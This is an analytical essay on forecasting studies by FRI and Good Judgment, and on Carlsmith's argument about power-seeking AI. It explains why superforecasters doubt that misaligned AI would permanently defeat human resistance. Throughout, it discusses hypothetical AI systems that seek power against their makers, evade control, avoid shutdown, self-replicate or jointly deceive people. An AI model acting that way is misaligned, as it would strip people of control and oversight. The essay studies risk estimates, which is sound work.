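# Why superforecasters doubt that powerful misaligned AI would defeat human resistance

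## The forecasters, the studies and the questions they answered

Superforecasters are generalists who have been among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. In three separate exercises since 2022, researchers have asked them to look much further ahead and estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity or permanently overpower it. Their typical estimate for this century has been 1% or less. Specialists in AI risk gave estimates about eight times higher in one exercise and more than a hundred times higher in another.

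Doubt that powerful AI will be built explains little of the disagreement about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al.) calls the 11 participants with low risk estimates the skeptics and the 11 with high estimates the concerned group. Both groups forecast whether "powerful AI" (AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains) would exist by 2100. The median forecast was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. At the end of the study, the median forecast that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% in the concerned group.

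If such a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's catastrophe forecast by its forecast of powerful AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. That chance is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. These figures are crude because medians of separate questions do not combine exactly, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The skeptics accept nearly all of the claim about capability, but they disagree with the concerned group about what powerful AI would lead to and how soon.

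In this study, "existential catastrophe" means only human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million throughout. A future in which billions of people survive but have lost control to AI systems would not count.

### How superforecasters earn the name

The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research effort led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It competed in a forecasting tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers forecast in seasons, and about the top 2% of scorers in each season became superforecasters. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, treats the results as important evidence about how people can make accurate predictions.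 Malcolm Murray took a typical route, described in Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster Malcolm Murray*. He read a newspaper column about the project, signed up for its third season and scored in the top 2%. He continued forecasting at Good Judgment Inc., the company that the project later became.

Superforecasters have shown, in open competition, that they are good at estimating the probability of events that soon either happen or don't. In the company's comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on this kind of judgment concerns geopolitical questions over zero to two years. They cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts, on some types of question, still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates (the past frequency of similar events) over 25 years, though they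 were far less accurate than at short range. Nobody has a track record on questions that resolve in 2100. Short-range skill also doesn't yet favor either side of the argument, since Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved since 2022 and beliefs about long-run risk.

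### Conditional forecasts

Many of the numbers in this debate are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. In 2023, FRI asked forecasters how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if a given question resolved positively by 2030.

A small worked case from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how the pieces fit. A forecaster puts the catastrophe at 1%. The same forecaster gives a 20% chance to some alarming development before 2030, and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 3.37% if it occurred and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighting each answer by its probability gives back the starting point:

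0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

FRI asked participants for the first conditional number directly and calculated the second from the rest.

The technique helps find the source of a disagreement. If two people differ about whether an event will happen, but give the same risk once they assume that it has, their disagreement about the risk comes from how likely they think the event is. If their estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred under that assumption, the disagreement has another source. A question whose answer would change a forecaster's view of the main question is called a crux, and the 2023 study was largely a search for cruxes.

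By the same arithmetic, a forecaster at 0.1% cannot coherently put more than a 10% chance on their forecast later rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its first large exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June through October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields that bear on existential risk. They forecast risks from nuclear war, engineered and natural disease, and AI, along with dozens of shorter-range indicators. Over four stages, they refined their individual forecasts and written reasons in discussion with teams, and FRI paid prizes for good rationales as well as for accuracy.

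Accurate forecasts about 2100 were hard to reward in 2022, so for questions that resolve after 2030, FRI used a method it calls reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. The table gives the median forecasts about AI that Rose Hadshar reported with FRI. About 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered these questions.

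| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. The superforecasters still rated AI the most likely single cause of human extinction among those they considered, about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. When FRI asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

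After the tournament, FRI asked a subset of participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the estimate for 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and their estimate for 2200 was 7%. The experts' estimate for 2100 was therefore about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the gap remained.

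The participants who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower risk forecasts than the rest. The median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. But the expert figure is based on five people, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage in the scoring came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts.

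Estimates of very small risks can also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when they were asked for percentages. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guessed that practiced forecasters would be less affected by the format, and a reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a lot. Nobody in that exchange had tested the effect on superforecasters. The gap between 0.38% and 3% is probably more informative than either figure alone.

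Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people forecasting such distant events look for evidence that confirms what they already think, because they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts.

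Other explanations concerned problems with the tournament itself. Several participants complained that their teams argued very little, that comments took a week or more to arrive, and that hardly anyone on their team knew machine learning. A reader of the paper pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Recruitment was also uneven, as about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent concern. If the superforecasters had never heard the best case for worry, their low estimates would deserve less weight.

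### Good Judgment's review of the Carlsmith report, 2022 to 2023

In the second exercise, superforecasters evaluated one detailed argument. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had written a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. In it, he considers whether misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could seize enough power by 2070 to leave nearly all humans permanently without control of their future. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and his own estimate of the probability that all six are true was 5%. His definition of "existential catastrophe" is broader than FRI's because it can include outcomes in which humans survive.

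Open Philanthropy funded the review through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, read the report. Working alone, they each gave a probability for every premise and wrote a review. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other as a team, and more superforecasters added their own judgments. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

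That final median was 1% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, up from 0.3% for the 21 forecasts made in isolation. The group's membership changed between the two rounds, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from discussion and how much from new members. The 1% median also describes the group poorly because individual forecasts varied widely. Totals in the first round ranged from effectively zero to 15%, and one reviewer answered "20% or around 0%."

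Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI directly. They gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put 6% on humanity going extinct or having its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because of a loss of control over AGI. That is six times their figure for Carlsmith's full argument, but this question had a later deadline, described the harm more loosely and assumed that AGI would arrive. Each of those differences raises the number, and the forecasts alone don't show by how much.

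### The adversarial collaboration, 2023

FRI's next study, which ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, was an adversarial collaboration designed partly to answer the complaints about the tournament. This format pairs people who disagree and requires them to state each other's views fairly, then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and then through a wider search. Neither group was a random sample, so the results don't describe superforecasters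 or experts in general.

The skeptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Between calls, participants argued in writing on a forum. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour each for a more careful look at four of the most promising. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median member of the concerned group spent 31.

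| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two sides hardly moved toward each other. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, explained that GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were reacting more strongly than they had expected. This reason had nothing to do with the skeptics' arguments. The largest source of convergence in the study was therefore a change of mind about how well society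 would respond, though with so few people this is only suggestive.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the rest. In a closing survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. The skeptics knew that the concerned group feared AI developers' incentives to cut corners, and the concerned group knew that the skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong at once. But the skeptics' summary of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

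Near-term evidence would not resolve much of the disagreement either. One of the questions expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

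### Four areas of disagreement

FRI found that the written disagreement clustered in four areas. The groups differed over:

1. timelines, or how long it will take until AI far exceeds humans in all relevant domains;
2. goals, or how commonly AI systems will develop aims that could lead to human extinction;
3. the difficulty of killing everyone, even for a very advanced AI;
4. the adequacy of society's response to the dangers.

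These reflected different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments without real cases behind them. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that this contrast may be partly structural, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen. That seems right to me, but it doesn't show whether the theory is correct.

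Most of the doubt that misaligned AI would defeat human resistance comes from the difficulty of killing everyone and the adequacy of the human response. Skeptics also made two related claims when qualifying their 90% forecast of powerful AI. They argued that AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans after AI could do most cognitive work, which would slow its deployment. A skeptic with the alias Ash argued more generally that developing and deploying technology takes time and iteration.

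## How much of the low forecast comes from the takeover step

Two forecasters might both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, one because they expect nobody to manage to build dangerous systems this century, and the other because they expect such systems to cause serious harm but think people would contain them. Good Judgment's review of Joseph Carlsmith's argument helps tell these views apart because the superforecasters gave a probability for every step of the argument.

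### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to judge, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

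His six premises, in plain words, are:

1. **Timelines.** By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
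5. **Disempowerment.** This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole sequence. The table compares Carlsmith's 2021 figures with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. Each entry in the "so far" columns is the product of the figures down to that row.

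| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.52% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.21% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all hold, meaning that APS systems exist, people badly want them, and safe ones are much harder to build. They thought a trillion-dollar failure was much less likely to follow, so the cumulative probabilities through the fourth premise were similar, at 10.4% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. For the fifth premise, the takeover step, the superforecasters' estimate was one-eighth of Carlsmith's.

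The superforecasters' median forecast was a 5% chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered, assuming AI systems had already sought power against their makers' intentions and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. A trillion dollars was about 1% of the world's output in 2021, so the damage could be severe and still leave governments, armies and most of the economy working.

Carlsmith thinks such damage would be harder to contain than an ordinary accident because a power-seeking AI would be working against the response. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it. He is more cautious about the familiar comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never came to control the fate of mice.

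### Swapping the fifth figure

The simplest way to measure how much the takeover step matters is to swap only that figure between the two forecasts. The superforecasters' product rises from 0.21% to about 1.7% with Carlsmith's 40% in place of their own 5%. Carlsmith's product falls from 5.1% to about 0.6% with the superforecasters' 5% in place of his 40%. Both results are calculated from the published figures, and nobody in the review forecast them.

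In percentage points, the share of the gap closed by swapping the fifth figure depends on whose estimate we start from. Raising the superforecasters' figure to Carlsmith's closes 1.5 of the 4.9 points between the two products, while lowering Carlsmith's to theirs closes 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because multiplied factors become sums. Carlsmith's product is 24.6 times the superforecasters', and his fifth figure is 8 times theirs, so the fifth premise accounts for log 8 ÷ log 24.6, or about 65% of the gap. The fourth accounts for 30% and the sixth for 27%. The first three premises offset 22%, since the superforecasters gave higher probabilities there.

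The fifth premise's share of the gap rises from 65% to about 89% if the calculation leaves out the sixth premise, which is partly a moral judgment about whether losing control destroys humanity's potential. Without the sixth premise, the products are 5.4% and 0.52%, which are the relevant figures for someone who only wants to know whether AI would take over.

The share of the low forecast that comes from the takeover step also depends on the trillion-dollar line, which Carlsmith offered as an example of high impact. If he had drawn it at ten trillion, fewer failures would have qualified for the fourth premise, and those that did would have been closer to a takeover. A forecaster with the same beliefs would then have given the fourth premise a lower probability and the fifth a higher one. Merging the two premises removes this dependence. Once alignment has proved difficult, Carlsmith's figures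 imply a 26% chance that misaligned systems both do great damage and go on to disempower humanity, and the superforecasters' figures imply 1.25%. That difference accounts for about 95% of the whole gap. The low forecast therefore comes mostly from doubt that misaligned AI would get from deployment to permanent victory, and the largest part of that doubt concerns what happens after the damage is done.

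### What individual reviewers gave for the fifth premise

The 21 superforecasters who reviewed the argument alone in September 2022 disagreed widely on the fifth premise. Their answers ran from zero to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. Seven gave 1% or less, while three gave at least 40%, which was Carlsmith's estimate. Knowledge of AI seems to have made little difference, since the median was also 13.5% among the ten listed as AI experts and 10% among the other eleven.

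Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every premise. Ten of the 20 gave the takeover step the lowest of their six probabilities, and two more had it tied for lowest. One of the ten was certain that alignment would be hard and that a trillion-dollar failure would follow, yet still put disempowerment at 20%, for an overall forecast of 12%. Another gave a 60% chance to the trillion-dollar failure and 1% to disempowerment after it. Both thought an AI disaster was likely under the assumptions they were given, but that people would probably recover from it.

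Other reviewers doubted an earlier step. One AI expert put only 2% on a failure of that size but 50% on disempowerment if it happened. This reviewer thought a serious loss of control was very unlikely to begin but could easily be impossible to reverse. The totals don't show this difference, since that reviewer ended at 0.04% and the one who gave 60% and then 1% ended at "Less than 1%."

By May 2023, after the group's membership had changed, its median on the takeover step had fallen to 5%.

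A separate set of reviewers, including philosophers and people who already worked on AI risk, answered nearly the same survey. Eleven of them gave a figure for the fifth premise, and their median was 50%, ten times the superforecasters' final median. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.5% because he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 20%. He thought correction would be fairly easy in a world with many competing powers, where people could control access to computing hardware and get help from other AI systems, unless capability jumped suddenly or many systems deceived people together over a long period. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 95%. He thought there were many ways that useful warning shots (harmful incidents, short of catastrophe, that show people the danger) could fail to happen, and he expected a poor response if they did happen.

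An anonymous reviewer in this set was also optimistic about warning shots, but thought they would prevent the trillion-dollar failure itself. The reviewer gave 10% to the fourth premise and 90% to the fifth. Trust in society's response can lower either estimate, which is another reason to read the two together.

### Why the direct forecast was 1% and not 0.2%

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the probability that all six premises are true, the final median was 1%, about five times the product of the median forecasts for the individual premises. This difference isn't necessarily an error, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

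An invented example shows why. Three people estimate the probability of each of two steps. The first gives 100% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the three people's own overall forecasts are 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. People who doubt different steps can all have higher overall forecasts than the product of the group's medians.

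Multiplying the medians can also give too high a total. In the September 2022 round, the product was about 0.9%, while the median of the stated totals was 0.3%. The product was therefore three times too high in that round and five times too low in the other, which makes it a poor estimate of the total, though it is still good for locating a disagreement.

Some forecasters also gave totals that didn't follow from their own steps. In the first round, twelve of the 21 gave totals that matched the product of their six numbers exactly or very nearly. Two gave far higher totals, one stating 5% where the product is 0.007% and the other 15% where it is 0.4%. Perhaps they thought the six steps left out other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, or trusted their overall impression more than the multiplication. The May 2023 medians alone can't show how much of the difference between 0.2% and 1% comes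 from mismatches like these.

This also limits the 65% figure, which describes the gap between the two multiplied chains. The two stated totals, 5% and 1%, differ only fivefold, less than the eightfold difference on the takeover step alone. If the superforecasters believed their 1%, at least some of them must have given more weight to the later steps, or to other routes, than their medians suggest.

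The superforecasters' 6% answer to the looser question, about losing control of AGI, suggests the same thing. Multiplying it by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4% for that path alone. That question's later deadline and vaguer harm may explain all of the increase over 1%, but people may also give lower estimates when a question is split into six steps.

The same group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. The two estimates can be consistent, since APS systems only need to excel at some powerful tasks, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justify so large a difference.

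### The argument that many steps must go wrong

The low-risk forecasters' general case for a low probability depends as much on the structure of the argument as on facts about AI. A takeover requires a series of events, and the whole series can't be more probable than its least probable step. Six steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 26%, and six at 60% each give less than 5%. Someone can therefore think each step is more likely than not and still have good reason to doubt that a takeover will happen.

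Detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps guards against that. It also explains why forecasters can agree with most of what the high-risk side says and still give far lower estimates.

Critics of this reasoning call its typical mistake the multi-stage fallacy. It covers several errors that happen to push in the same direction:

- People may judge a later step without fully taking in the assumption that the earlier ones happened.
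- They may avoid very high probabilities because 97% feels overconfident, and many slightly lowered figures multiply into a much lower total.
- The chain may leave out other routes to the same result.

In its survey, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the total they got by multiplying the steps differed from the forecast they would have given without breaking the question into steps.

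Reluctance to give high figures doesn't explain the superforecasters' low total very well. Such reluctance can make a total much too low. If six steps each deserve 95%, the right total is 74%, while a forecaster who lowers each one to 85% gets 38%. But the superforecasters gave the first two premises 80% and 90%, higher than Carlsmith's figures, and their total is low mainly because they gave one premise only 5%. Forecasters avoiding extreme numbers would have put that premise closer to the middle.

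Routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out probably add little to the superforecasters' forecast. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, pointed out one such route, in which someone deploys an AI system that doesn't even look attractive to deploy. His own figures for the premises multiply to 30%, and he predicted 35% to 40% for AI-related existential catastrophe by any route. By his estimates, then, the other routes add between a sixth and a third to the figure from the premises. Adding the same proportion to the superforecasters' 1% gives at most about 1.3%.

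The discussion of Carlsmith's report in Lifland's group is evidence against tying low forecasts too closely to forecasting skill. Lifland expected a lot of skepticism, but almost all the members seemed to put disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. This was an informal impression of one group's discussion, so it is weaker evidence than Good Judgment's survey, but it does show that practiced forecasters can read the same argument and reach estimates close to its author's.

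### Does the damage change the odds?

The main reason for a low estimate for the fifth step could be that forecasters didn't take the earlier steps into account. The steps are correlated, because whatever makes a trillion-dollar failure likely, such as AI systems that are very good at evading control, also makes a takeover likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the world is dangerous, meaning that AI systems are much better at gaining power than people are at stopping them, and a 95% chance that it is safer. In the dangerous world, trillion-dollar damage has a 50% chance of happening and leads to a takeover 60% of the time. In the safer world, it has an 8% chance of happening and leads to a takeover 1% of the time. The overall chance of damage is about 10%, close to the product of the superforecasters' estimates for the first four premises.

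If the forecaster averages the two takeover figures, weighting them at 5% and 95%, the answer is about 4%. Those weights don't account for the damage. Damage is much more common in the dangerous kind of world, so once it has occurred, the chance of being in that world rises from 5% to about 25%, and the chance of a takeover rises to about 16%, four times the forecaster's answer. If the superforecasters made a mistake of this size, correcting it would raise their 5% to 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure.

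Their forecasts don't show that they did. Each question stated its conditions, and people who practice conditional forecasts should be better than most at using them. Correlation can also lower the answer. If the disaster alarmed governments enough to halve the chance of a takeover in both kinds of world, the correct figure in the example would be 8%. The example does show that a forecaster needs to decide what a trillion-dollar failure would reveal about the world before forecasting what would follow it.

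Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage but still weak enough for people to correct would have to fall within a narrow range of ability. If capabilities rise quickly, few systems would spend long in that range, and most of those that could do the damage could also defeat human resistance. His argument directly challenges the superforecasters' 5%, but it depends on how fast capabilities rise and on whether doing that much damage takes nearly as much ability as defeating a global response. A trillion dollars of damage is far short of control over everyone, and many systems could cause it together through smaller failures without any one of them being close to victory.

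### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

Soares and Lifland also object to how the many-steps argument is framed. It treats catastrophe as requiring a long series of events, and survival as the result if any one of them fails to happen. They think it is at least as natural to see survival as the outcome that requires many things to happen. Soares replaced the six premises with three of his own, at 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined 77% chance of catastrophe. He considered even that a little low, and said that most of the remaining chance of survival came from having more time than he expected.

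Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they can be confident of winning. He thought people should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity. Stopping one dangerous system doesn't achieve that if another developer can build the next one. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that reaching a state where nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity is important, and that his report could have emphasized it more.

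Both descriptions refer to the same event, so the choice between them can't change its probability. The probability depends on how many chances AI would get. If each serious incident has an independent 5% chance of ending in a takeover, the chance of a takeover is 5% with one incident and about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Carlsmith's figure for the fifth premise is also 40%. A superforecaster who pictured one disaster and one response could therefore answer 5% while agreeing with Carlsmith about how dangerous each incident would be.

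The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that incidents are independent, because people may learn from them. If the response to each incident halves the danger of the next, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, ten incidents give a total of just under 10%, and further incidents add almost nothing. People who disagree about whether survival needs everything to go right are therefore partly disagreeing about whether society would get better at containing AI faster than AI gets better at escaping. The fifth premise is worded to cover all power-seeking up to 2070 combined, so a forecaster who read it carefully would have included every incident in the 5%.

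### Why Carlsmith moved only slightly

By the time the superforecasters finished, Carlsmith had already raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He said their forecasts had changed his view only somewhat. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had considered AI risk rated it lower than he did.

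The last reason is stronger than it may sound, because someone who expects disagreement shouldn't change his mind much when he finds it. Suppose Carlsmith was at 10% before seeing the results, thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come in below him, and would have gone up to 14% if they hadn't. To be consistent, he should go down to 9% if they do, because 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 9% = 10%. These figures are invented, but Carlsmith accepted the principle behind them: if higher forecasts would have made him more confident in his view, lower ones should make him less confident. He hadn't written down a prediction in advance, but he believed he would have expected the superforecasters' numbers to be lower than his own.

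The superforecasters' numbers, the 2022 tournament, and the absence of any sign that markets or academic economists expected explosive growth from AI together also made him somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning.

Carlsmith also raised a point against his own view. He thought much of the disagreement was about how much weight each consideration deserves, since the two sides mostly have the same considerations in view. Such weighing is hard to set out in a written review, and it may be where successful forecasters have their greatest advantage. If so, finding nothing new in the reviews is a weaker reason to leave an estimate unchanged than it seems.

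## Why surviving an AI catastrophe is not the same as keeping control

The fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument is about who holds power, and the superforecasters gave it a 5% probability. FRI's studies mostly asked instead whether people would die out or suffer a collapse from which they never recovered. A forecaster can be almost sure that some humans would survive a conflict with AI and still expect humanity to lose it. A very low forecast of extinction is therefore weak evidence against a takeover until we know the reasons behind the forecast.

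### Four outcomes

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. An event that killed billions of people would not be extinction if anyone survived, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and a process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need some further way to eliminate the survivors. FRI's 2022 tournament used a slightly broader definition, which counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

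In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, "existential catastrophe" includes unrecoverable collapse, in which some people survive. A collapse counts as unrecoverable if world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

The output threshold allows for far more survivors than the population threshold does. If 500 million people each produced $1,500 a year, world output would be $750 billion, so hundreds of millions of people could be alive in a collapsed world. The duration requirement is strict because the collapse would have to last a million years, and our species has existed for only hundreds of thousands. A population of 800,000 growing by 1% a year would pass one million in under 25 years. It could stay below one million for that long only if something kept it small, such as a ruined planet or a hostile AI.

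Mass death with recovery means that a large share of humanity dies but the survivors rebuild and still control their own future. FRI asked about the deaths but not the recovery. It set the threshold at more than 10% of all people dying in the tournament and more than 60% in the 2023 study, within five years in both cases.

Disempowerment, the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise, is a permanent loss of control that people may survive. FRI's closest question was when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future." For this to count, AI had to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. Such displacement is not quite Carlsmith's disempowerment, because some participants thought it could be good.

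Other work on AI risk groups outcomes differently. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers futures in which most or all humans are killed. This includes disasters that leave many survivors but excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. The survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked for a single probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A researcher who expected everyone to die and one who expected people to live on without power could therefore give the same answer. The gap between that survey's figures and FRI's 0.38% or 0.12% reflects different questions as well as disagreement about AI.

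### Three test cases

Three imagined futures show how far the definitions come apart.

| Future | Extinction | FRI's unrecoverable collapse | Over 60% dead within five years | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few million survivors in remote places | No | Only if they stay very poor or very few for a million years | Yes, if the deaths came that fast | Yes, if AI holds the rest of the world |
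| Comfortable humans who no longer decide anything | No | No | No | Yes, if it is permanent |
| Collapse followed by recovery | No | No | Depends on the death toll | No, if people also regain control |

Suppose three million people survive in remote places. That is above FRI's population threshold, but each survivor would have to produce more than $333,000 a year to lift world output to $1 trillion. The world would meet the output condition at once, but it would meet the duration condition only if the survivors never recovered. Whether they have lost control depends on what happened to the AI. They have lost control if it runs the rest of the planet, even if nothing ever disturbs them, but not if it stopped working when the power stations did and left them alone on a damaged planet.

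FRI's headline forecast of existential catastrophe doesn't capture scenarios in which humans live comfortably after losing control to AI. One skeptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power and said it would be surprising, and in most situations upsetting, if it didn't. This skeptic thought such an AI would have at least somewhat pro-human values because people would train it on human data. Someone with this view can put existential catastrophe near zero while treating a transfer of power as close to certain. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast during the study because they had moved some of the probability from existential catastrophe to "takeover," not because they had become more hopeful that humans would stay in charge.

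Skeptics gave some weight to a future in which mass deaths, wars or economic disasters bring down civilization, after which humanity recovers and either controls AI or doesn't develop it. But surviving the collapse wouldn't guarantee that recovery. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's warning that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

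### Why skeptics think killing everyone would be hard

Part of the skeptics' doubt is about whether AI would have the means to cause extinction. The possible developments before 2030 that they said would change their minds most tended to involve new lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Blake, a skeptic, thought people could probably someday build an AI that could create technology able to cause extinction, but probably not in the 77 years left before 2100.

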